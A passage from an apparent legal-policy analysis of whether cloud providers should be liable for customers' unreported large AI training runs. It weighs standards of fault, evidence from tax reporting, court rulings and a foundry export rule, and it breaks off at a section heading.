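All four are hard to establish. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which is about corporate wrongdoing in general, argues that a government also has to show that adding gatekeepers deters wrongdoing more cheaply than other systems of liability. It describes this as difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove to skeptical policymakers. If this reasoning holds for unreported training, lawmakers should first consider larger fines for developers, personal penalties for their executives and rewards for employees who report violations.

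Direct penalties on the developer are probably adequate for a rich American laboratory, but not for a shell company or a foreign developer with no American assets. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine of $10,000 would deter hardly anyone who trains large models, but that does not show that direct penalties are inadequate, because Congress could raise the fine.

Cloud providers have little private incentive to check that customers report their training runs, because they earn the same rent either way. Egan and Heim note that providers may already check large customers to make sure they can pay, but a creditworthy customer can still hide a training run. The biggest American providers have reputations and government contracts to protect, and Microsoft publicly called for customer checks in 2023. But they have also invested in some of their largest customers, as Amazon and Google have in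 Anthropic, which gives them a reason to avoid causing those customers trouble. A small provider may depend on a single large account, and some companies would check a customer less carefully to win a rental like the one in the hypothetical case, which brings in $86.4 million.

Whether a provider can reliably prevent the violation is less clear. Kraakman distinguishes gatekeepers, who can stop a violation by refusing to cooperate, from whistleblowers, who can report it. A cloud provider could do either. Refusing to rent prevents an unreported run only if no other provider will take the customer. Reporting the run depends less on the customer's alternatives, because the government knows about the run even if the customer then cancels and goes elsewhere. But a developer that means to hide a run can still look for a non-reporting provider before signing a contract.

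Large American providers are the hardest to avoid, because a customer that needs tens of thousands of connected chips has fewer alternatives than one that needs a few hundred. That customer could still escape notice by splitting the run between several of them. Customers can easily avoid any one small provider, so liability for small providers would have to cover all those that could host a meaningful part of a run. A customer trying to avoid American providers would turn to foreign ones.

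Large providers can also act at the lowest cost per customer. They already employ people to comply with export controls, and they can spread the expense over many sales. For a small provider, setting up checks costs much more relative to its revenue. Lawmakers could limit this problem by exempting providers that couldn't host a reportable run in a reasonable time. A provider with 2,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed, for example, would need about four years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The exemption would have to account for runs split across several providers. Whatever the size limit, providers that still face a penalty may refuse honest customers.

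Holding a small cloud provider liable may not help when the developer can't pay its penalty, because the provider might not be able to pay its own either. It may own chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but if it borrowed money to buy them, the lender will usually have the first claim on them. A large American provider can pay, and it has offices and executives that the government can reach. A foreign provider may be rich, but the government would need some leverage over it, such as control of its supply of American chips.

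The case for holding cloud providers liable is therefore strongest for large American providers that rent to foreign or poorly funded developers. It is weaker for small providers and very weak for foreign providers that the US government can't regulate. Even for large American providers, there is a better case for requiring them to report what they know than for penalizing them when their customers fail to report.

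### Evidence from tax reporting

Nobody has measured how well gatekeeper liability works for training runs, because no such rule has taken effect. The closest well-measured parallel is income tax. Employers report their workers' wages to the tax agency, while many self-employed people are the agency's only source of information about their earnings.

In Denmark, Henrik Kleven and four co-authors worked with the tax authorities on a large experiment, published in 2011 as *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. They found that people had evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, but on 37 percent of the income that they reported themselves. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income. NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*,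 attributes low evasion in rich countries more to the difficulty of cheating than to any reluctance to cheat.

American figures have the same pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), from the federal tax agency, gives misreporting rates for income with different amounts of outside reporting:

| Country | Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Reported by a third party | 0.3% |
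| Denmark | Reported only by the taxpayer | 37% |
| United States | Wages, which employers report and withhold tax from | 1% |
| United States | Substantial outside reporting but no withholding, such as interest and pensions | 6% |
| United States | Little or no outside reporting, such as income from sole proprietorships | 55% |

The US rates come from audits for tax years 2014 to 2016, and the IRS's projections assume that people's behavior hasn't changed since. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, writes that the IRS has delayed an update due in fall 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*, the 2024 publication was still the most recent in mid-November 2026.

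Outside reporting may not fully explain these large differences. The Danish researchers chose at random whom to audit, but they couldn't randomly assign people to salaried work or self-employment, and people who want to hide income may prefer to be self-employed. Business income is also harder to calculate correctly, even for honest people, because it depends on which expenses count. Still, these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.3 and 37 percent.

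Withholding further complicates the comparison. American employers take tax out of workers' pay and send it to the government, so a worker who underreports wages may have to explain why the government has already received tax on them. Cloud providers withhold nothing comparable, so the 6 percent misreporting rate for income that others report without withholding tax is a fairer guide to what provider reports might achieve than the 1 percent rate for wages.

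The biggest difference between the two cases is that an employer knows the wage it reports, because it paid it, while a cloud provider required to report every training run above 10^26 operations would have to infer what its customer was doing. If the law instead required reports of every rental above a certain number of chip-hours, the provider could use its own accounts, and the government could compare its report with the developer's. The tax evidence is therefore a good argument for requiring providers to report large rentals, but a much weaker one for penalizing a provider that failed to recognize a reportable run.

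Tax agencies can also make that kind of comparison because the employer and the worker each file a report. Under provider-only liability, the developer files nothing, so the government would have no second report that could reveal a false or missing one from the provider. It would still rely on a single unverified source, with the provider in place of the developer.

Employers also have less reason than cloud providers to keep quiet. A business can normally deduct wages from its taxable profit, so hiding them would raise its tax bill. A cloud provider gets no such benefit from reporting a customer and might lose the account. In the model in *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016), third-party reporting would fail if employers and workers could easily collude. Collusion can't last in a firm with accurate records and many employees, because any employee may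 expose it. By the same logic, a huge cloud company would have trouble hiding a customer's run for long. But at a provider with a dozen staff and one important customer, everyone who knew might have a reason to stay silent.

Tax agencies also deal with millions of taxpayers, while only a small number of companies train very large models. A tax agency can't examine everyone each year, so it relies on employers' reports to find the returns worth checking. A government could put inspectors in every known frontier laboratory for less than a large agency spends on routine audits. Provider reports would be a useful check on those laboratories, but the government could realistically get the information in other ways. The reports would be more useful for finding developers the government didn't know about.

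The tax studies measure the effect of third-party reports, not how large a penalty it takes to get third parties to file them. Banking offers some evidence on that. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 US regulators didn't enforce banks' duty to report large transactions, and that few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, though customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. This is a single case, and other things may have changed at the same time, but it suggests that a reporting duty for cloud providers would do little until the government showed that it would penalize providers for ignoring it.

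### Customers that move abroad

Egan and Heim make the most detailed case for working through cloud providers. They start by noting that a seller can't take back a chip or control its use once it has left the country, whereas a provider can cut off a rental at any time. A provider can therefore stop a run still in progress, while a fine on the developer may come a year after the model is finished.

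Egan and Heim also expected the burden to fall on few companies. In 2023, the firms offering the most advanced computing power included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle, all of which could afford to make the checks. Customers wanting enough chips for a frontier model usually had to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would know about the order in advance. They proposed warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

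Egan and Heim argue that cloud providers should check their customers and report those that match a high-risk profile. They want substantial penalties for providers that deliberately ignore these duties, and they want the government to be able to order a provider to suspend a customer. They don't argue that a provider should be liable when its customer fails to file a report. Someone could accept their whole proposal and still think that only the developer should be liable for its own failure to report.

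Egan and Heim concede that if only the United States required the checks, it could make American providers less attractive and push customers who value privacy toward providers it can't reach, in places with looser rules. Over time, it might then know less about large training runs than before.

How many customers would move depends partly on price. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent of top speed. If a foreign developer beyond the reach of American fines gains $15 million by hiding the run, it will pay at most about 21 cents more per chip-hour to hide it. If an American provider charged $2, the developer would have no financial reason to move to a foreign provider that charged $2.25. If both providers charged the same, even a small dislike of the paperwork might be enough to make it move.

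The customer also needs another data center that can handle the run. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority contained the right chips. That estimate is old, and 10 megawatts is not much power for a run of 10^26 operations. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once servers, networking and cooling are included, so 10 megawatts can supply about 7,000 of them, which would take more than a year to finish the run. Newer chips do more work per watt, and data centers have grown quickly, so lawmakers should not count on a lack of capacity abroad.

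Under the January 2024 proposal, a French developer using a US cloud provider in Virginia could have moved its run to that provider's own subsidiary in Dublin, which the proposal didn't cover.

An American developer gains much less by moving abroad if it has its own duty to report. It still has to report the run and risks a fine if the government finds out that it didn't. Moving does make detection less likely, because it removes an American provider that might have told the government. The risk that developers will move abroad is a strong objection to provider-only liability, under which moving would free them from reporting altogether, but a weaker objection to making both companies liable.

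When a foreign developer rents from a foreign provider, the United States has to use some other kind of pressure. Egan and Heim propose trying diplomacy first and threatening to withhold American chips only if that fails. They suggest an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to apply them. If most countries with large data centers adopted the same checks, customers would gain little by moving to another country.

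Commerce could also, in principle, make training reports a condition of a license under the November 2026 export rule. A data center in Johor that wanted more American chips would then have a reason to report a large run, even if it had no office in the United States and Malaysian law didn't require a report. A data center that could buy enough chips from China would have much less reason to report.

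## What must a provider know before it is at fault?

Under the January 2024 proposal, a cloud provider would have been at fault if it was aware that a customer was very probably training a reportable model and did not report it. Lawmakers could require the government to prove more or less than that. Their choice affects how closely providers look at their customers, because a provider penalized only for what it knows has a reason not to investigate.

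### Four standards of fault

Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report any customer's training run above 10^26 operations. A developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and trains a model on them at 40 percent of their top speed. The run takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the provider does not report it.

Under strict liability, the government need only prove that the run took place on the provider's machines and went unreported. The provider can't defend itself by showing that it was careful or that the customer lied. It therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant, and it has reason to make any check that costs less than the penalties the check prevents. But the provider also pays penalties for runs it couldn't have recognized, such as one that passed the threshold only because the developer trained the same model further elsewhere. It can avoid those penalties only by turning customers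 away.

Under a negligence standard, often expressed as "should have known", the government has to prove that a reasonably careful provider would have discovered the run. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B < P × L*.

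Suppose an engineer can review a large rental for $100,000, the review has a 5 percent chance of revealing an unreported run, and a missing report costs the public $10 million. The expected benefit of the review is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000, which is more than the review costs, so skipping it would be negligent. The $10 million figure is the weak point, because nobody knows what a missing report costs the public. A negligence standard gives a provider an incentive to make the checks a court would expect, but not to do more.

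Under a knowledge standard that includes willful blindness, the government must prove that the provider's staff either knew about the run or strongly suspected it and avoided confirming it. Negligence depends instead on whether a careful provider would have noticed the run. A provider with no monitoring system is therefore less likely to be liable under the knowledge standard, but once its staff have strong suspicions, it can't avoid liability by leaving them unconfirmed.

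Under an actual knowledge standard, the government has to prove that someone at the provider actually knew. That is hard in a large company, where a salesperson may know that the customer rented 40,000 chips and an engineer may recognize the traffic as training, but neither puts the two facts together.

An actual knowledge standard also gives a provider a financial reason not to monitor. Suppose monitoring costs $500,000 a year and would reveal one reportable run, and reporting that run brings a 20 percent chance of losing an account worth $17 million in profit. Monitoring then costs the provider $3.9 million a year on average and creates a reporting duty it wouldn't otherwise have. Under a negligence standard that required monitoring, the provider would risk a penalty for not doing it. At $2 per chip-hour, the maximum penalty for this rental under the 2024 proposal would be $345.6 million.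 Even a 5 percent chance of paying that would cost the provider $17.3 million on average, so it would monitor.

### Willful blindness

The US Supreme Court set out a test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. Pentalpha, a manufacturer, had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without disclosing the copying. As Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a defendant is willfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but didn't is negligent. The Court held that neither recklessness nor negligence was enough to make a company liable for inducing patent infringement.

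The 2024 proposal's definition of knowledge is easier to satisfy, because awareness of a high probability is enough. "Willful avoidance" of facts, like "conscious disregard" of them, is evidence of that awareness, but the government doesn't have to prove it as a separate element. Suppose a sales manager concludes that a customer is almost certainly training a reportable model, and does nothing. She may not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, because she has taken no deliberate step to avoid learning more, but she has knowledge under the proposal's definition.

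### "Knowledge" and "should know" in the 2024 proposal

The preamble's phrase "knows or should know" describes negligence if "should know" has its ordinary legal meaning, whereas section 7.308 required "knowledge".

The definition of knowledge offers a way to reconcile the two passages. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it also covers variants of the term, such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe". If "should know" was loose shorthand for "reason to know", it required awareness of a high probability, and the passages agree.

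The rest of the proposal supports that reading. It would have required a provider to use "reasonable due diligence" when a customer claimed to be a US person, and to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that foreign resellers complied with the reporting rules. Section 7.308 contains no such language about discovering a direct customer's training run. The drafters could have required care there too, but they required knowledge instead. A court would also normally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble. A careless provider would therefore probably have escaped liability, though its lawyers might well have advised against relying on that.

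The difference is large for a provider that doesn't monitor its customers. If "should know" meant negligence, failing to monitor could itself put the provider at fault, at least if it could easily afford monitoring. Under the knowledge standard, a provider that never installed a monitoring system hasn't necessarily avoided learning any particular fact. But if Commerce had read the provider's yearly certification and told it that its procedures were inadequate, and the provider had changed nothing, it would have had trouble claiming innocent ignorance later.

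The proposal's definition of a covered transaction may matter more than its definition of knowledge. A covered transaction was any that "could result" in the training of a covered model, so a provider didn't have to know that such a run was taking place. Suppose Commerce had set the threshold at 10^26 operations and a foreign developer had rented the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical case. The upper bound calculated from the provider's bills would have shown that a covered run was possible, even though the actual run, at 40 percent of top speed, would have stayed below the threshold. Read literally, the rule might have required a report based on the invoice alone if the provider knew that the customer was foreign and developing AI models. That is close to strict liability for large rentals. A court might have rejected this reading because it would require reports on many customers that never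 train a large model.

Once the duty to report arose, the provider's state of mind no longer mattered for civil penalties, because section 7.309 prohibits any failure to file. A provider that knew about a run but missed the deadline because an employee was on vacation would have committed a violation. Commerce could therefore expect "unintentional" violations even though the duty begins with knowledge.

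### Red flags and self-blinding

Under the Commerce Department's long-standing guidance for exporters, a seller can generally take the customer's word about who will use a product and for what, as long as there are no red flags. If there is a red flag, such as a customer that won't explain what the product is for or an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, the seller has a duty to inquire. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the seller should hold off on the sale or take the matter to the department.

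The same guidance warns companies not to "self-blind". A company can't protect itself by, for example, telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. Commerce usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty. By this standard, a cloud provider has probably blinded itself if it deletes a question about intended use from its order form after a reporting law passes, but probably not if the form never asked.

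The November 2026 export rule, which also depends on knowledge, goes further. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect owners from the listed countries. A data center that asked nothing would find it harder to claim it had no reason to know.

Copyright law uses the idea of a red flag differently. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a company that hosts users' files from liability, but not if it ignores facts that make infringement apparent. The Act doesn't require the company to monitor its service. As Ochoa explains, courts have concluded that both actual and "red flag" knowledge must concern specific infringing activity. A host can therefore know that some of its users are infringing copyright without having to search for those users.

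The difference matters when a provider knows about its customers only in general. Among the 200 customers with large clusters in the earlier example, the provider can be sure that some are training, but the probability for any one customer is only 5 percent. For a customer that the classifier flags, it rises to about 63 percent. Neither *Global-Tech* nor Commerce's definition gives a number for "high probability". A 63 percent chance that a customer is training at all may not be enough, especially since the run may be too small to report. Under the export guidance's approach, though, the flag would be a reason to ask the customer, and not asking would be evidence of conscious disregard.

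### Liability for serving a wrongdoer

Two recent Supreme Court cases limit when a company is liable for what its customers do. One arose from an attack on January 1, 2017, when a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US law that makes anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism liable for damages. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it.

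In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The companies had dealt with ISIS much as they dealt with their billions of other users, and the complaint mostly concerned what they had failed to do. The plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal ends.

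The Court also explained that the more direct and extraordinary a defendant's help is, the more readily a court can infer that it meant to take part. But the help must contribute to the wrongful act, which here is the failure to report. Renting 40,000 chips to one customer under a negotiated contract is far more substantial help than letting someone open a Twitter account, but it doesn't help the developer avoid filing a report. A provider would have to do more, such as splitting the invoices to disguise the size of the run.

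In the second case, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, for continuing to serve people who shared songs illegally. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, 9–0, on March 25, 2026. The Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable because it had neither induced its users' infringement nor provided a service tailored to it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Crouch (2026) stresses in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that a provider isn't liable simply because it knows about infringement and continues to provide service.

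Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left more room for liability based on aiding-and-abetting law, as Knobbe Martens explains in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule could let even a provider with full knowledge escape liability.

Rented chips have many lawful uses, so a cloud provider would generally be in the same position as Cox. It might lose that protection if it advertised itself as a place to train large models without telling the government. Ochoa describes how the Supreme Court applied this principle in 1911, when it held a film company liable for selling an unauthorized *Ben Hur* film that it had advertised for public showings. The Court contrasted that company with a liquor seller who merely knows or suspects that a buyer has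 unlawful plans.

### A reporting duty of the provider's own

Neither ruling stops Congress from requiring cloud providers to report training runs. *Taamneh* interpreted the words "aids and abets" in one statute. *Cox* concerned contributory liability for copyright infringement, which, as Crouch notes, the copyright statute has no framework for. Both cases were about when a company shares responsibility for another's wrong. A provider that breaks its own duty to report is responsible for that breach, so the government doesn't have to prove that the provider helped the customer or wanted the run to stay hidden.

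In *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that when legislatures wanted online services to remove content, they had apparently imposed that duty by statute. Its example was a 1996 law that it had partly struck down under the First Amendment, so the Constitution still limits what Congress can require. A duty to report computing use should raise fewer constitutional problems than a duty to remove content, because it doesn't stop anyone from speaking. In 1974 the Court rejected banks' constitutional challenge to a law requiring them to report large cash transactions. Federal law also requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, but doesn't require them to monitor users. Congress could write a similar rule for training runs or choose a stricter standard of fault.

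Congress could also make a provider liable for the developer's missing report. If the law only prohibited aiding and abetting the failure to report, courts would probably follow *Taamneh* and most providers would escape liability. To avoid that result, Congress could specify that a provider is liable if it knew, or should have known, that its customer owed a report and hadn't filed one.

### Four providers

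Suppose each of four providers hosts the run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and has its own duty to report it. The first never asks what the chips are for. The second asks, and the customer falsely says it will use them to run a chatbot. The third's monitoring system flags a probable large training run, but its staff ignore the alert. The fourth has agreed by contract not to inspect the customer's work, which is also encrypted.

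| Provider | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge, including willful blindness | Actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks about use | Liable | Probably liable | Liable if staff thought a reportable run highly probable | Not liable |
| Gets a false answer | Liable | Not liable if it made reasonable checks | Not liable unless other facts exposed the lie | Not liable |
| Ignores an alarm | Liable | Liable | Probably liable | Liable only if someone realized what the alarm meant |
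| Barred from looking | Liable | Depends on what it could still see | Not liable unless it agreed to the bar to avoid knowing, or other records made the run obvious | Not liable |

The provider that never asks is probably negligent, because sales staff already negotiate a rental this large and one more question takes almost no effort. It could reply that a dishonest customer would have lied, so asking would have changed nothing. That defense is weaker if the customer simply didn't know that a report was due and would have answered truthfully. Under the knowledge standard, the size of the order matters because the chips would pass 10^26 operations at about 32 percent of top speed. If the provider's staff realized that the customer was using all of them to train one model, they had good reason to think the run was reportable. If they never thought about it, the government would have a weak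 case.

The deceived provider did what a careful company would do, unless it had evidence that the customer's answer was false. If staff noticed that the cluster had almost no outside traffic, which would be odd for a chatbot with many users, they should have asked again. Lawmakers could protect this provider further with a safe harbor for good-faith checks.

The provider that ignored its alarm has the weakest defense. It could argue that so many alarms are false that its staff didn't believe this one. That would be more convincing if they had looked into it and found an innocent explanation. The provider would have been safer under an actual knowledge standard if it had switched off the monitoring system before the rental began, but under the broader knowledge standard, switching it off to avoid alarms would be evidence of willful avoidance.

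If a provider has agreed not to look at what a customer runs, whether it is at fault depends largely on why it agreed. Developers have ordinary security reasons to keep a provider's staff away from their models, so agreeing to encryption is not in itself suspicious. But a careful provider would use the billing, power and traffic records it still has. A provider would look willfully blind if it began offering contracts with this restriction after the reporting law passed and advertised that it could never learn enough to report a customer.

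Strict liability penalizes both a provider that was deceived and one that ignored its alarm, while an actual knowledge standard may penalize neither. Negligence and the broader knowledge standard usually penalize only the provider that ignored its alarm. These two standards differ most in how they treat a provider that never asks, which negligence would push to start asking.

### Penalties so far

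No federal duty to report a customer's training run has ever taken effect, so the government has never been able to penalize a cloud provider for failing to file one, and no court has had to decide how much a provider must know to be at fault. SB 1047's duties for cluster operators never took effect either. The November 2026 export rule exposes data-center operators to penalties based on which customers they serve, but it has been in effect for less than three weeks.

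Export cases against other kinds of suppliers suggest how the government proves knowledge. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Some of its employees in China had known that the university was the real customer. Similarly, a cloud provider's staff could learn things from talking to a customer that the provider's power meters would not show, such as which company will own the finished model.

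## When should a provider be able to rely on its customer's word?

The government may penalize a cloud provider for not reporting a training run, or the customer may sue it for reporting one. "Safe harbor" can mean protection against either, but the two protections are separate. A good-faith reliance safe harbor protects the provider from the government's penalty if it made specified checks and had no reason to doubt its customer's answers. Reporting immunity protects it from the customer's lawsuit. American banks have reporting immunity when they report a suspicious customer, but the government can still fine them for failing to report others they should have.

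### Requests to Commerce

The January 2024 proposal had no reliance rule for training reports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to add one that would let a provider accept a customer's certification of whether the customer's model met the conditions for a report. The coalition argued that providers can't monitor customers' software closely enough to tell, and lack the resources and expertise to find out in other ways. This argument is believable for a small web host, and for the question of whether a model could help a hacker, but it is too strong for the size of a run. Even without the customer's certification, a provider that bills for 20,000 chips by the hour can calculate the most operations they could perform.

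The coalition asked that a provider be allowed to treat a business customer as a US person if it signed up from a US IP address, gave a US billing address or certified that it was a US person. A foreign developer could therefore pass by signing up through a US server, and because the proposed rule required no training reports on US persons, the provider wouldn't have to report its runs. Under the coalition's requests, if a foreign company didn't disclose its owners, the provider would satisfy the rule by asking at least twice in good faith, and again each year, so a developer could keep its ownership secret by not replying.

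Other participants disagreed about how much checking was worthwhile. The coalition's filing cites the Motion Picture Association, which argued in February 2022 that web hosts and domain registrars counted as IaaS providers. That argument concerned which companies the rules should cover rather than certifications, but accepting it would have left fewer companies exempt. The coalition also quotes a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure. The committee was considering hackers, who can do damage with a few cheap servers. A false name is probably less useful to a developer that has to negotiate for thousands of chips.

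The best argument against relying on a customer's signature came from Commerce itself, in a 2025 rule for chip factories.

### The captioning rule

The coalition took its idea from a regulation on television captions. Programmers supply the shows, and distributors such as cable companies carry them. The Federal Communications Commission (2016) made each responsible for the captioning problems that are primarily within its control. Section 79.1(g)(7) of the federal regulations (eCFR) lets a distributor rely on a programmer's certification that its captions comply. If the certification is false, the distributor isn't responsible unless it "knows or should have known" that it was false. For example, a cable company that had received hundreds of complaints about one channel's garbled captions probably couldn't rely on that channel's certification.

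The coalition's request for AI models left out two parts of this rule. It didn't mention that reliance ends when the provider should have known better, and it didn't propose that customers certify to the government. Television programmers must file their certifications with the Commission every year, so the Commission can see who hasn't signed and whom to pursue for a false statement.

An earlier version of the captioning rule might suit cloud computing better. It required distributors to seek certifications from programmers. If a programmer didn't make one available within 30 days of a written request, the distributor had to report the programmer to the Commission, which listed it in a public database. A similar list of developers that had rented thousands of chips and refused to describe their plans would be short and useful to investigators.

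Missing captions are also much easier to discover than missing training reports. Anyone watching with captions on can notice they are missing and complain within 60 days, and the distributor must then investigate. These complaints are often why a distributor should have known that captions were missing. A cloud provider would get no complaints from the public about an unreported training run.

### Conditions for reliance

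A reliance rule usually has several conditions, beginning with a signed certification. The certification is useless if the form has the wrong questions. If the question is whether *this rental* will exceed 10^26 operations, a developer that splits a run between two providers can truthfully answer no to both, even though the model's total is above the threshold. The questions should cover the whole model, including training done elsewhere. They should also be about facts, such as the expected number of operations, because a customer asked whether its model is "covered" may misread the law and honestly give the wrong answer. The certification can also be wrong, without anyone lying, if a purchasing manager signs it without talking to the engineers.

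A rule can also prescribe checks, such as confirming who owns the customer and comparing its answers with its order. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that under the 2024 proposal, providers would learn whether Commerce accepted their judgments about risk only when it was too late to change them. A fixed list tells providers in advance which checks they must do, but it also lets dishonest customers prepare for them. If the list requires only a certificate of incorporation and a US address, a shell company will have both. Requiring "reasonable" checks is harder to game, but the provider may have to argue in court about what was reasonable.

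A provider should also lose the right to rely on a certification when other facts contradict it. If it loses that right only when it actually knows the certification is false, its sales staff have a reason not to ask follow-up questions. If it loses the right when it should have known, as in the captioning rule, the safe harbor mostly protects providers that weren't negligent anyway, though it would still have some value because providers would know in advance which checks a court expects.

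A list of specific red flags is a reasonable compromise. One red flag could be an order far larger than the certified run needs. If a developer certifies a total of 2 × 10^25 operations but rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days for that run alone, the chips would average only 13 percent of their top speed. The developer may have a good explanation, such as spare chips for experiments, but the provider should ask for it. A drawback is that staff may ignore a warning sign that isn't on the list.

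The customer should have to renew its certification after events such as a change of ownership or purpose, and probably every quarter as well, because the provider may not find out about these events unless the customer tells it. A form signed at the start of a three-year lease is weak evidence of what the customer is doing in the third year. Even with yearly renewal, a 90-day run can begin and end between two signatures.

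Providers need to keep records because the government may discover a run years later, from the finished model. If a provider saved the signed form but deleted its power and usage readings, it could prove what the customer told it, but an investigator would have little evidence for checking whether that was true.

The last condition is that the penalty moves to the customer if the customer lies. This is the weakest part of a reliance rule. A judgment-proof developer already can't pay the penalty for failing to report, so a second penalty for false certification gives it nothing more to lose.

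Provider liability is most useful when the developer has few assets, or none that the government can reach. If such a developer's signature fully protects the provider, neither company has much reason to make sure the government gets a report. Requiring a senior officer to sign under penalty of perjury would help, if the government can arrest the officer. Otherwise, lawmakers would need to give less weight to these developers' word.

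### The foundry rule

Foundries, the largest of which is Taiwan's TSMC, make chips to other companies' designs. Chips above a certain performance level need an export license, so a foundry has to know how powerful a customer's finished chip will be. A customer that wants to get restricted chips into China has a reason to understate the chip's performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier guidance treated a product as suspicious if it combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips. The Bureau (2025) explained that this hadn't worked because some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limit, and a customer could order a chip just below 50 billion transistors, then hire another company to package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts barred foundries from analyzing the design file, and even with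 the file, a foundry could find it hard to assess the chip's performance. Cloud providers have a similar problem with code they aren't allowed to read and models that developers train partly elsewhere.

The Bureau concluded that foundries should not rely solely on a customer's attestation. Its January 2025 rule presumes that a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometer technology, or anything more advanced, is a restricted data-center chip. The foundry then needs a license unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

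- **Trusted designer.** The government has approved the company that designed the chip, or the designer qualifies as "authorized".
- **Foundry's own check.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packager's check.** One of the packaging companies on a government list makes the same attestation.

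For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, with no ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It must also give the foundry information, which the foundry passes on to the Bureau every quarter. The foundry completes a vetting form that covers, among other subjects, whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" on the form counts as a red flag. From April 2026, authorized status was to last at most 180 days after the designer applied for full approval, so it would only cover designers waiting to join the approved list.

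The Bureau made foundries file the reports because only a few can make these chips, while many companies design them. The same reasoning applies to the largest cloud providers and their customers.

In November 2026 Commerce narrowed the routes in the same rule that restricts remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and that it depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Korean trade report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that the foundry's and packager's checks no longer overcome the presumption for designers from countries of concern, such as China and Russia, or from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Those designers can now use only the trusted-designer route. 이 says the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast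 Asia from having AI chips made in versions that stay below the transistor limit. But small designers without approved status were the main users of the closed routes, so an honest startup in Singapore may now need a license too.

TSMC has ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders that use 16-nanometer or more advanced technology, unless the customer gets a US license, according to The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC could previously examine the technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs and decide whether they were exempt. So within two years, Commerce had rejected the customer's word as sufficient evidence, and for designers from some countries it had also rejected the supplier's measurements.

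A rule for cloud computing could similarly presume that a rental is for a reportable run if the chips could perform 10^26 operations at top speed. The provider would have to report the rental unless the government had vetted the developer, or unless measurements by the provider or an approved auditor showed that the run was smaller. The 20,000-chip rental in the hypothetical case could perform up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so the presumption would apply. Readings showing that the chips averaged 40 percent of top speed would overcome it.

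That measurement would be less conclusive than a transistor count, because a developer can later train the model further on someone else's computers, while a chip's transistor count is fixed once the chip is made. But a wrong presumption would do less harm in cloud computing. A foundry that can't overcome the presumption may have to stop an order, while a cloud provider would only have to file a report and could continue to serve the customer.

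### The copyright safe harbor

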